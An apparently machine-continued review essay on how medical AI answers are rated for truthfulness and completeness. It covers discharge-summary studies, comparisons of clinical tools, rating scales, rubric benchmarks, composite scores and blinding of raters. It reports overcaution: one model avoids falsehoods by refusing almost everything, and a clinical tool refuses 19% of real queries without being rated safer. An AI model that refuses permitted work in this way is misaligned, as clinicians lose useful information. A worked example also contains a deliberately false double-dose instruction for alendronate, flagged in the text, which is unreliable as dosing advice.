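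A medical model can score perfectly for avoiding falsehoods without being useful. MediPhi did this by refusing almost everything, just as GPT-3 could score well on TruthfulQA by replying "I have no comment". MediPhi's result doesn't show that other models must refuse more to accept fewer falsehoods. GPT-4o accepted far fewer falsehoods than Gemma without refusing almost everything.

The discharge letters also show how truthfulness and source fidelity can conflict. A summary that repeats the advice about cold milk agrees with its source, so it would pass a fidelity check. With the basic prompts, the models accepted 46.1% of the falsehoods in clinical notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit.

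### Discharge summaries that said less

In a large Dutch study, a model left more out than physicians did but showed no sign of making fewer errors. It should have made fewer if saying less makes a text more accurate. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, took 292 letters that physicians at a university hospital in Groningen had written in one week of April 2025. For each patient, GPT-4o also wrote a summary from the clinical notes, through a tool built into the hospital's record system. The tool's prompt told the model to leave out routine details and not to infer anything beyond the notes.

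Eight clinicians rated the summaries without knowing which ones the model wrote, and two of them read each pair. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on three axes and said whether they would trust it for routine clinical use.

| Median score | Model | Physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 | below 0.001 |
| Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| Conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 | below 0.001 |
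| Total | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0.34 |

The model's summaries were less complete than the physician's but no more correct. The equal totals don't show this because the model scored higher on conciseness, which offset its lower completeness. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and in nine cases neither reviewer trusted the model's.

A likely explanation is that the claims the model left out were no more doubtful than the rest. Mehri and colleagues examined the 20 model summaries with the lowest completeness scores. Ten lacked part of the clinical course (what happened to the patient in hospital), and nine lacked part of the management plan. These central facts were probably in the notes, so there is little reason to think the model left them out because they were doubtful. Its brevity more likely came from the prompt or from a poor choice of what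 to include.

The finding that correctness was similar is much weaker than the number of pairs suggests. Most scores were close to the maximum. By the study's categories, the model's summary scored clearly lower than the physician's on correctness in about five pairs and clearly higher in about two. For completeness, it scored lower in about 24 and higher in about ten. The reviewers also didn't have the patients' records, so they could notice a contradiction or an implausible statement but not a plausible falsehood, such as the wrong date for a scan. Mehri and colleagues report that the reviewers identified no hallucinations, but reviewers without the records would probably have missed many of the inventions in the Beijing consent forms.

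The Groningen study is therefore good evidence that a model can lose completeness, and only weak evidence that it gained no accuracy in return.

Williams and colleagues also compared a model's discharge summaries with physicians' in an earlier study, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. Mehri and colleagues summarise the study as finding that GPT-4's summaries were comparable to physicians' in accuracy and overall quality, more concise and more coherent, but occasionally omitted information and so needed human oversight. Xie, Gao and colleagues cite research on discharge summaries in which models made more factual errors than physicians. Neither account suggests that the models became more accurate than physicians by saying less.

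### General models and specialised clinical tools

The most direct evidence that one system can beat another on both truthfulness and informativeness comes from tests of the tools that doctors now use at work. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared two AI assistants for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models on 1,000 benchmark items. A later version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, used newer models and added 100 queries that doctors at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had typed into an AI assistant during their work.

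Twelve US physicians rated the answers to these 100 queries without knowing which system had written them, as Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, describes. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4. The 1,800 ratings of six systems work out at three for each answer. Averaged over the four axes, the scores were:

| System | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 3.62 |
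| GPT-5.2 | General model | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Search engine summary | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical tool | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical tool | 3.17 |

The physicians rated the general models above the clinical tools on correctness and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, on completeness. Their safety ratings showed no statistically significant differences, but their written comments on OpenEvidence and Google AI Overview often mentioned incomplete content and omissions that could affect safety.

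Spichak (2026) reports in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that UpToDate's maker objected that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce and that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard. The team had published its scoring rubric and some sample queries, but not the full set. The objection is a fair reason to be careful about ranking the systems, but it doesn't explain why the general models would come out ahead on both correctness and completeness.

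Another comparison from June 2026 came to the opposite conclusion about which type of tool is better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts scored OpenEvidence against newer general models, again on real queries and with separate scores for accuracy and completeness. In an analysis limited to OpenEvidence users, OpenEvidence came first on both measures and GPT-5.5 came last on both. People may favour a product they already use, so that analysis isn't a neutral ranking. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, however, a general model, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, did better than OpenEvidence and another specialised system in a blinded rating at several centres.

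Whichever ranking is right, the systems that physicians rated as more accurate in the first two studies were mostly also the ones they rated as more complete. The same happened when retina specialists scored chatbots against their colleagues, and when physicians scored replies to patients after discharge. These results disprove the claim that a more complete system must be less accurate. They are still compatible with a trade-off within every system, because differences in ability between systems can easily outweigh any difference in caution.

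UpToDate Expert AI was clearly the most cautious system in the *Nature Medicine* study. It refused 19% of the real queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, yet the physicians didn't rate it significantly safer. If the other systems answered most of those 19 queries correctly, UpToDate's users lost information and gained little protection. If many of the answers were wrong, the refusals were worthwhile, even though they lowered the tool's completeness score.

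## How rating forms separate or mix the two

The same answer can do well on one rating form and badly on another. Suppose a patient asks, "My doctor has given me a weekly alendronate tablet for osteoporosis. How do I take it?" A model replies with eight claims:

1. Alendronate slows bone loss.
2. Take one tablet on the same day each week.
3. Take it first thing in the morning, before you eat.
4. Swallow it with a full glass of plain water.
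5. Wait at least 30 minutes before eating or taking other medicines.
6. Heartburn and stomach ache are common side effects.
7. Tell your dentist that you take it.
8. If you forget a tablet, take two the next morning.

Claim 8 is false, because a patient who forgets a tablet should take only one. The answer also omits two warnings. The tablet can injure the gullet, so the patient should stay upright for at least 30 minutes after taking it, and should stop the tablets and call a doctor if swallowing becomes painful. If a physician decides that a good answer needs claims 2 to 7 and both warnings, the model's answer contains six of the eight needed items.

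An editor could make just one correction, either deleting the false claim or adding the warnings. The table gives plausible scores for the original answer and both edited versions. The last row compares each version with a short answer that contains only claims 2 to 5.

| Form | Original answer | False claim deleted | Warnings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for accuracy and completeness, 1 to 5 | 3 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 3 and 5 |
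| One accuracy score with anchors that mention omissions | 2 or 3 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Three categories | Inaccurate | Accurate but incomplete | Inaccurate |
| Counted facts | 88% true, 75% of needed content | 100% true, 75% of needed content | 90% true, 100% of needed content |
| Weighted criteria | 29% | 51% | 77% |
| Preference over the short answer | Worse on unwanted content, better on omissions | Equal on unwanted content, better on omissions | Worse on unwanted content, better on omissions |

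Deleting the false claim improves the verdict on the three-category form, but adding the warnings doesn't change it. On the form with weighted criteria, adding the warnings raises the score far more than deleting the false claim does. A team may therefore end up with a different model depending on which form it tunes for.

### What the points on a scale mean

Separate scores for accuracy and completeness can show a trade-off, but only if the anchors keep the two apart. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*, tested five models on 20 questions about high blood pressure in pregnancy. An obstetrician-gynaecologist scored the 100 answers for factual accuracy with these anchors:

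| Score | Anchor, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely accurate | 23 |
| 4 | Generally accurate, with only minor omissions or imprecision | 58 |
| 3 | Partially accurate, with factual errors but no direct clinical harm | 19 |
| 2 | Potentially misleading, could lead to inappropriate behaviour | 0 |
| 1 | Clearly incorrect or clinically harmful | 0 |

More than half of the answers scored 4 for accuracy, and that score doesn't show whether an answer left something out or stated something loosely. All 20 of Gemini's answers scored 4. Two clinical experts gave them a median of only 2 out of 5 for overall quality, so they evidently lacked something that the accuracy score doesn't identify.

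The ambiguity also affects the study's main result. Liu, Tong and colleagues report that 19% of answers contained factual inaccuracies, counting only scores of 3 or lower. The share of answers containing something inaccurate or imprecise could be anywhere from 19%, if every score of 4 was for an omission, to 77%, if every 4 was for imprecision.

These anchors also combine accuracy with harm. The alendronate answer contains a factual error, so it can't score more than 3, but whether it scores 3 or 2 depends on how dangerous the rater thinks a double dose is. If the false claim is deleted, no anchor fits the answer well, because everything left is true but the omissions aren't minor. A rater would probably give it a 4, although a strict one could argue for 5 because it has no errors, or for 2 because the missing warnings could lead the patient to lie down too soon.

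The rectal prolapse study handled omissions better. Its accuracy scale was defined only by errors, from "minor inaccuracies" at 4 to "serious errors" at 1. Leaving out general information lowered only the completeness score, unless the omission made the answer's central conclusion misleading. Raters still have to judge when that exception applies, but it is narrow enough that most omissions affect only one score. Raters also recorded separately whether an answer left out anything critical.

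### When most answers get top marks

A ceiling effect occurs when so many texts score at or near the top of a scale that their scores no longer show the differences between them. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* reports a median accuracy score of 5 out of 5 for all five models. Each model answered 15 questions, so the median is the eighth-highest score, and up to seven of a model's answers could contain errors without lowering it.

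Raters found every answer from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity fully accurate, but only 10 of DeepSeek's 15. The median scores did not show this difference, but a statistical test that used all the scores detected it.

Completeness was also close to the ceiling, with medians from 90% to 100% and no significant difference between models. Yet DeepSeek's answers had critical omissions on 5 of the 10 questions where the raters could check for them, compared with 1 of 10 for Gemini and none for the others. DeepSeek and Gemini had the same median completeness, 90%. The percentage counts every item equally, so a critical omission barely lowers it. (The five models differed significantly in critical omissions overall, but with ten questions each, no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.)

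More detailed forms can spread scores out. All five models had a median of 4 out of 5 on a single question about overall quality. Their medians ranged from 55 to 80 out of 100 on EQIP, a 20-item checklist for patient information. EQIP also covers presentation and usability, so its wider range doesn't mean the models differed that much in truthfulness or completeness.

Harder questions can also reduce a ceiling effect. Researchers who keep easy questions can at least report how many answers fell short of the top score, which is more informative than a median when most answers get full marks.

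### One category for each answer

Some studies put each answer into a single category instead of scoring each quality. Safwan, Karam and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, tested older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, along with OpenEvidence, on questions about functional hypothalamic amenorrhea, in which stress, undereating or heavy exercise stops a woman's periods. Three experts, blinded to the model, chose one category for each answer, and a fourth settled disagreements:

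- accurate and complete, if it agreed with guidelines and covered the key clinical points
- accurate but incomplete, if it was correct but left out clinically important details
- inaccurate, if it contained anything incorrect, misleading, unsupported or potentially unsafe

The form has no category for an answer that is complete but partly false, which is the kind of answer a model would write if it became more informative but less truthful. If the alendronate answer included both warnings, it would still be rated "inaccurate", the same as an answer that got everything wrong.

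Under these definitions, one wrong number makes a whole answer inaccurate. Asked how common the condition is, Gemini replied that it affects about 30% of women of reproductive age. It had apparently confused prevalence with the condition's share of cases in which periods stop, which OpenEvidence put at 20% to 35%. The rest of Gemini's answer correctly listed the main risk factors.

The categories also make it unclear how to calculate completeness, because nobody rates how complete an inaccurate answer is. For the 11 patient questions, Safwan and colleagues calculated the share of *accurate* answers that were complete. For the 15 clinician questions, they calculated the share of *all* answers. The choice affects how the models compare:

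| Clinician questions | Accurate | Accurate and complete | Complete, share of all answers | Complete, share of accurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 15 | 14 | 93% | 93% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 14 | 10 | 67% | 71% |
| Gemini | 12 | 10 | 67% | 83% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 12 | 7 | 47% | 58% |

Gemini ties with ChatGPT 3.5 on one measure and leads by 12 percentage points on the other. It leads only because the second measure excludes inaccurate answers, and three of Gemini's answers were inaccurate. Errors can therefore raise a model's completeness score by removing answers that would otherwise have counted as incomplete.

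A fourth category, "complete but partly inaccurate", would fix most of this. Two yes-or-no questions, one about errors and one about omissions, would do the same with no more work for the raters.

### Counting facts

Moramarco and Savkov replaced general impressions with counts. Three general practitioners read ten medical reports, each with a short summary by a person and four by computer programs. They counted the facts in the person's summary (R), the facts in each generated summary (G), the facts that appeared in both (R&G), and the facts in the generated summary that were correct according to the full report (C). The scores are:

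Precision = R&G ÷ G

Recall = R&G ÷ R

Accuracy = C ÷ G

As in DocLens, precision here is the share of facts that the person also chose to include, not the share that are true. One of the programs copied the first three sentences of each report, and its accuracy was 100% but its precision was 44%. Mistaking that precision for truthfulness would lead a reader to conclude that most of what it wrote was false.

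If the physician's list of needed content replaces the person's summary, the alendronate answer has a precision of 6/8, a recall of 6/8 and an accuracy of 7/8. Precision doesn't distinguish the true claim about bone loss from the false one about doubling the dose, so comparing accuracy with recall is the way to look for a trade-off between truthfulness and completeness.

Raters don't always agree on what counts as one fact. The three doctors counted two, three and five facts in a single sentence about an 83-year-old diabetic woman who wanted foot care. Their scores agreed much more closely than their counts did, because a rater who splits sentences finely increases both the numerator and the denominator of each score.

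Raters who count errors can still miss some. One generated summary stated that a patient's weight had "dropped from 201 pounds to 201 pounds" and that she had lost 24 pounds in the past month. According to the report, she had lost 3 pounds in the past month and 24 in total, so both statements are wrong. Moramarco and Savkov describe the first as the only hallucination the doctors found.

### Points for each criterion

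A rubric lists what an answer to a particular question should and shouldn't contain, and assigns points to each item. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

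Physicians write the criteria, but a language model applies them. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a procedure in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grading model checks separately whether the answer meets each one. An answer that meets a negative criterion contains something it shouldn't, so it loses points. The score for a conversation is the total divided by the positive points available, and the overall score is the average over all conversations.

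A physician might write this rubric for the alendronate question:

| Criterion | Points | Original answer meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the weekly schedule | +4 | Yes |
| Says to take it before food in the morning, with plain water | +6 | Yes |
| Says to wait 30 minutes before eating | +5 | Yes |
| Says to stay upright for 30 minutes | +9 | No |
| Says to stop and call a doctor if swallowing hurts | +8 | No |
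| Says to tell the dentist | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 18 points and loses 8, so it scores 10 out of 35, or 29%. If the physician hadn't thought of the double dose, no criterion would penalize it, and the answer would score 51%. *K-QA*'s list of reference statements has the same weakness. A rubric is better at measuring completeness than truthfulness, because physicians can list most of what an answer needs but can't foresee every false claim a model might make.

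Points for good content also make up for points lost to errors. With both warnings added, the answer scores 77% even though it still recommends a double dose.

The choice of conversations and criteria has a large effect on the scores. OpenAI published results for the same seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on three versions of HealthBench:

| Version | What it contains | GPT-4o (lowest) | GPT-5 with thinking |
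|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Realistic health conversations | 32.0% | 67.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | Challenging conversations | 0.0% | 46.2% |
| HealthBench Consensus | Criteria that at least two physicians validated | 88.7% | 95.7% |

The two models are 35 percentage points apart on the full benchmark, 46 on the hard version and 7 on the consensus version. The consensus version has a clear ceiling effect, probably because criteria that several physicians agree on tend to be basic. GPT-4o's answers on the hard version may have contained useful information despite its score of zero, since negative points can cancel positive ones.

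A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask at work. *MDIA* (2026) reports that it has 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations. It also reports that the best score published with the benchmark was 59.0%, by OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Clinicians, and warns of a possible conflict of interest when a benchmark's provider also sells the models.

HealthBench Professional also adjusts scores for length, because longer answers tend to meet more criteria just by mentioning more things. The adjustment subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000, so a 5,000-character answer loses about 9 points. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports these adjusted scores.

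This penalty discourages padding but not the addition of minor content. In the alendronate rubric, a one-point criterion would add 2.9 points to a score out of 100. A model could add 500 characters to meet it, lose 1.47 points and still raise its score. The penalty depends only on length, so it is the same for a safety warning as for an equally long list of things the patient didn't ask about.

### Choosing the better of two answers

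Physicians who compare two answers side by side don't need to agree on what a score of 4 means, but their choice can still mix two qualities. On one axis in the Med-PaLM 2 study, Singhal, Tu and colleagues asked raters which answer had more content it shouldn't have, "either because it is inaccurate or irrelevant".

If the alendronate answer contained "The US approved alendronate in 1995" instead of its false claim, which is true but useless to the patient, it would still lose to the short answer on this axis. A study could separate the two problems by asking about false content and irrelevant content in separate questions.

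Ratings on the knowledge recall axis depend partly on how much an answer contains, although the axis sounds like a measure of truthfulness. Raters chose the answer that was better at mentioning "a relevant and/or correct fact". They preferred Med-PaLM 2's answer in 80.1% of pairs and the physician's in 8.8%, the model's largest lead on any axis.

In another part of the study, raters judged answers to 140 questions one at a time, considering correct and incorrect recall separately, and the results were almost equal. Raters found evidence of correct recall in 97.1% of both Med-PaLM 2's and the physicians' answers. They found no sign of incorrect recall in 93.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 95.0% of the physicians'. The two parts of the study used different questions from the same sources, so most of the difference in results probably comes from the form. An answer needs only one correct fact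 to pass a yes-or-no judgement of correct recall, but additional correct facts help it in a side-by-side comparison. Med-PaLM 2's answers to the 140 questions had a median length of 794 characters, compared with 338 for the physicians'.

A comparison also shows only how the answers differ. The original alendronate answer and the short one both omit the two warnings. Raters would say that the short answer omits more, because it also leaves out the side effects and the dentist, but the result would not show that both answers lack the most important safety advice.

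### The halo effect

Even with well-written anchors, raters' impression of one quality can influence their score for another, which psychologists call the halo effect. An answer that looks thorough may get a higher accuracy score than its claims deserve. If this happens often, blinded ratings will hide a trade-off between informativeness and truthfulness, because the extra content that introduces errors also makes raters more lenient about them.

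A direct test for a halo effect would keep the errors the same and change only the amount of true content. Half the raters could score the alendronate answer as it is, and half could score a version with six more true claims. The anchors would have to describe only how serious the errors are. If they also covered the *share* of claims that are true, the longer version would deserve a higher score. None of these rating studies ran such a test, so the evidence for a halo effect is indirect.

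In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated three models' answers to 30 patient questions from Reddit, without knowing which model had written each one. They scored several qualities from 1 to 5 and also flagged any made-up facts.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
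| Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Ratings that flagged a made-up fact | 0 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

The physicians flagged a made-up fact in only one of 450 ratings, yet they scored ChatGPT half a point higher than Gemini for accuracy. The models ranked in the same order for accuracy as for completeness. Either a halo effect or raters treating omissions as inaccuracies would explain this.

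Another explanation, however, is that an answer can give wrong advice without making up a fact, for example by telling a patient to wait when the problem is urgent. The physicians did score ChatGPT highest for appropriate urgency. Three models are also too few to establish a relationship between two scores, and the scores for logical consistency were almost equal, so any halo effect didn't extend to every quality.

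An example from the Med-PaLM 2 study also fits a halo effect. To the question "Can incontinence be cured?", the original Med-PaLM replied in three sentences that the problem is common, that treatments include medication and surgery, and that a cure depends on the cause and severity. Med-PaLM 2 gave a longer answer with a definition, more causes and more treatments. Raters preferred the longer answer on nearly every axis and judged that the shorter one had more inaccurate or irrelevant content, though nothing in it appears false or off the point. Singhal, Tu and colleagues suggest that length may have raised the ratings of the model's answers. The same effect could explain why the retina specialists gave a one-line referral with nothing false in it 4 out of 10 for accuracy.

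Other results show that raters can distinguish the two qualities. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which research teams built systems to write parts of discharge summaries. Three clinicians scored each of the six best systems from 1 to 5 on several axes. For the section on what happened in hospital, the system from a Yale laboratory came second for completeness (3.52) and last for correctness (2.59). The UF-HOBI system came fourth for completeness (2.48) and second for correctness (3.36).

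The clinicians could see the original section beside each generated one, which may have made errors easier to notice. Showing raters the original may therefore reduce a halo effect, although only an experiment like the one above could show how much it helps. A halo effect probably exists in some medical ratings, but it isn't strong enough to make separate scores useless.

### Turning two scores into one

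Many studies combine their axes into a composite score, which makes ranking easy but requires deciding how to weigh truth against completeness. Adding a long alendronate answer to the comparison shows how much this decision matters. The answer makes 14 claims, including all eight needed items, but five of the claims are false. All five are about the drug's history and chemistry, so they wouldn't change what the patient does.

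| | Short answer | Original answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Share of needed content | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 1.50 | 1.63 | **1.64** |
| Product | 0.50 | **0.66** | 0.64 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.67 | **0.81** | 0.78 |
| At least 95% true, then most complete | **Passes** | Fails | Fails |
| Harm points (fewer is better) | 8 | 10 | **0** |

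An answer here gets 4 harm points for recommending a double dose, 3 for each missing warning and 1 for any other missing item. Each of the three answers ranks first under at least one method.

Adding the scores for truthfulness and informativeness lets a gain in one fully offset an equal loss in the other. A product or harmonic mean favours balanced answers and gives zero to any answer that scores zero on either quality. All three methods weight the two qualities equally. An answer with 64% true claims and full coverage therefore gets the same score as one with only true claims and 64% coverage, although few doctors would consider them equally safe.

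First requiring a minimum standard of truth avoids this, but the result depends on how high the standard is. At 95%, only the short answer passes. At 85%, the original answer passes too, and ranks first because it is more complete, even though it recommends a double dose. Weighting by harm is the only one of these methods that puts the original answer last, which seems right. It is also the hardest to apply, because physicians have to judge how serious each error and omission is, and they may not agree.

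Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, set a minimum standard for completeness instead. Their benchmark has 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria that all count equally. They argue that an average score rewards answers for meeting scattered criteria while missing important safety checks. Their alternative gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria. An answer that meets *s* criteria, where *s* is at least ten, gets a score of

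(*s* − 9) ÷ 21.

Meeting 10 criteria earns 5%, meeting 20 earns 52% and meeting all 30 earns 100%. The team set the minimum at 10 because physicians' own answers to 285 sampled cases met an average of 10.2 criteria.

The 11 models Zheng and colleagues tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored 17.8% to 32.9% with the minimum. Most of this difference, which they call a persistent gap in coverage, comes from the formula. If every answer from a model met 15 or 16 criteria, with an average of 15.6, the model would meet 52% of the criteria but score about 31% with the minimum, even though no answer fell below ten. The gap therefore isn't evidence that the models' correct content was scattered.

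The minimum also specifies only how many criteria an answer must meet, not which ones. An answer can meet 20 minor criteria, miss every safety check and still score 52%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't capture how serious an error is, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. A short list of criteria that every answer must meet would address their original concern more directly.

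In the discharge-summary competition, the choice of method changes the ranking of real systems. For the hospital-course section, Xu and colleagues averaged scores for completeness, correctness, readability, and an overall comparison with the original text. The Yale system and UF-HOBI had nearly the same average (2.44 and 2.49), although one was much more complete and the other much more correct. An average can hide false content, as the quality score did in the consent-form study.

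| System | Completeness | Correctness | Average of all four | Official rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WisPerMed | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.29 | 1 |
| EPFL-MAKE | 3.29 | 2.83 | 2.58 | 2 |
| UF-HOBI | 2.48 | 3.36 | 2.49 | 3 |
| Yale | 3.52 | 2.59 | 2.44 | 4 |
| de ehren | 2.28 | 2.99 | 2.27 | 5 |
| aehrc | 2.31 | 3.05 | 2.10 | 6 |

If a system had to score at least 3 for correctness before its other scores counted, only WisPerMed, UF-HOBI and aehrc would pass. aehrc would move from last place to third, and the system in second place would be excluded. If only completeness and correctness counted, with equal weight, Yale would overtake UF-HOBI and almost tie with EPFL-MAKE for second place. WisPerMed comes first under both rules because it has the highest scores for completeness and correctness. Readers can work out these rankings because Xu and colleagues published the separate scores along with the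 averages.

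## What blinding hides and what it leaves visible

A physician may score the same answer differently if they believe a chatbot wrote it rather than a colleague, even when the rating form separates accuracy from completeness. Most rating studies therefore hide the source. In several of these studies, the raters identified the source anyway, probably in part from the length of the texts. Length can also affect a score directly.

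A study that calls its raters blinded may be hiding any of four things from them:

| Hidden from the raters | Bias this should prevent |
|---|---|
| Whether a person or a model wrote the text | Scoring by a general opinion of AI |
| Which model wrote it | Favouring a familiar product |
| What the study expects to find | Scoring to confirm or refute it |
| The other raters' scores | Following a senior colleague |

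Few studies hide all four. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues, 2026), three orthopaedic surgeons scored answers about hip replacement without knowing which of five AI systems had written each one. But the surgeons settled disagreements by discussion, and the study recorded only the agreed score, so one persuasive surgeon could have decided it.

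In *Urology consultants versus large language models* (Eckrich, Ellinger and colleagues, 2024), the four raters were co-authors and had also written the human answers. They didn't score their own answers, but they knew what the study was about and whose answers were being compared with the chatbots'. The raters in *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* were more independent. Two physicians from outside the project, neither of whom had used the AI system, scored visit notes from before and after its introduction.

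### Removing the clues

Blinding usually starts with deleting phrases that reveal the source. Eckrich and colleagues removed passages in which a chatbot disclaimed any medical qualification or advised the reader to see a doctor. Removing the disclaimers matters little, but advice to see a doctor can be the most important part of an answer. Without a line such as "go to hospital if you also have a fever", an answer is less complete and perhaps less safe, and the raters are judging a text that no patient would have received. The urologists marked 2.8% to 18.9% of the chatbots' answers as potentially hazardous, depending on the chatbot, compared with 0.6% of the consultants' answers. The deletions may have contributed to that gap.

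In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer questions about mouth cancer better when they can search the German guideline. In the first round, the system with access to the guideline cited sources in 89.3% of its answers, and the others did so in 6% to 25%, so any rater could guess which was which. For the second round, the team used a program to delete citations from every answer, then checked 50 answers by hand to confirm that the program had not removed any clinical content.

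Uniform formatting removes another clue to a text's source. *Can AI Write MCQs?*, which compared exam questions by ChatGPT and by nursing educators, put every question into the same template, and the shared hospital template in the consent-form study probably helped in the same way. But formatting can be part of the quality that raters are judging. The AI-assisted leaflets in *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease* had a recognisable structure designed for patients. Removing it would have hidden the source better but might have made the instructions harder to follow.

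Researchers shuffle the texts and give them codes. In their first round, Vollmer and colleagues replaced each model's name with a letter from A to F. This hid the names but showed which answers came from the same model. With 150 answers under each letter, a rater could come to expect good answers from a particular letter. Alalman and colleagues avoided this by giving every answer its own random code.

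Raters may see texts one at a time or side by side. Side-by-side comparison makes small differences in quality easier to see, but also differences in style. If raters know that each pair contains one answer by a physician and one by a model, recognising the source of one answer tells them the source of the other. Under a standard psychological model of such judgements, someone who correctly identifies the source of 70% of single texts would correctly identify the sources in 77% of pairs.

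### Does knowing the source change the score?

The best way to find out whether knowing the source changes ratings is to show the same text to different raters and change only the stated source. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment that did this with chest X-rays. Radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine received correct or incorrect diagnostic advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when the label said AI, and this effect did not clearly depend on whether the advice was correct. The label made no significant difference to the other doctors' ratings.

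*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' written answers to 150 patient questions on HealthTap, an American telemedicine site, with GPT-3's answers to the same questions. Three physicians scored all 300 answers knowing who or what had written each one. Six other physicians from the same institutions scored them without knowing. Each of the six saw 75 answers by doctors and 75 by GPT-3, and never both answers to one question, so every answer received three scores in each condition.

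The physicians who knew the source scored GPT-3's answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy and completeness. The blinded physicians gave both sets of answers similar scores (p = 0.23 for accuracy and 0.27 for completeness). The change between the two conditions was also significant on both measures. This matters because a significant difference and a non-significant one may not differ much from each other.

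Because different people did the scoring in each condition, this is weaker evidence than a label experiment. The three unblinded physicians scored GPT-3's answers for an earlier part of the study and the doctors' answers later. If they had become more lenient by then, it would look like a bias against AI. Greater overall strictness can't explain the result, because it would have lowered both groups of scores equally. The very small p-values come from the large number of answers, and nine physicians are too few to show how common the bias is in the profession.

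The same bias could have affected the study's other results. Shekar and colleagues classed 44% of GPT-3's answers as having low accuracy, based on scores from physicians who knew that an AI had written the answers.

They also tested the effect of labels directly, in an experiment with 100 members of the public. People trusted GPT-3's more accurate answers more when they were labelled as written by a doctor (4.55 out of 5) than when they were labelled as written by AI (4.10). Their ratings of completeness did not differ significantly between the two labels.

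Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, found no difference between blinded and unblinded scores for AI responses. Five hospital physicians in Israel first put 25 of their own clinical dilemmas to three AI systems and rated the 75 responses. They then sent 25 new dilemmas to the research team and received four unlabelled responses to each, three from AI systems and one from a human researcher. The median rating of the AI responses was 4 out of 5 both times (p = 0.90).

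This doesn't show that knowing the source has no effect, because the two stages differed in much more than blinding. In the first stage, the physicians wrote their own prompts and could ask up to ten questions per dilemma. The second stage used different dilemmas, and researchers wrote the prompts and gave all the responses a similar layout, length and style. Cited sources were also relevant more often in the first stage (99% against 86%). A bias against AI in the first stage could have cancelled out the benefit of asking one's own questions. The physicians also rated their satisfaction with the responses, and the study did not assess clinical accuracy.

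A more recent experiment also found that the label had little effect. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they thought it came from. This result limits how large the label's effect can be in that setting, but doesn't show that it is zero. Physicians may have become less suspicious of AI since they rated GPT-3, but deciding whether to follow a consultant's advice also differs from scoring a text for accuracy.

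Raters who know that a model wrote a text could also score it higher. The clinicians in *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema* knew that ChatGPT had written the recommendations, and the researchers note that novelty could have raised the ratings as easily as scepticism could have lowered them.

A label most affects the measured trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness when it changes the two scores differently. Suppose a model's answers are as accurate as physicians' and more complete. If raters who distrust AI take half a point off its accuracy and nothing off its completeness, the results will show a false trade-off. The unblinded physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study lowered both scores, which would make a model look worse overall without necessarily creating a false trade-off.

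### Can raters tell anyway?

In the urology study, blinding failed almost completely. When Eckrich and colleagues asked the raters whether a consultant or a chatbot had written each answer, the raters correctly identified 99% of the consultants' answers and 98% of the chatbots'.

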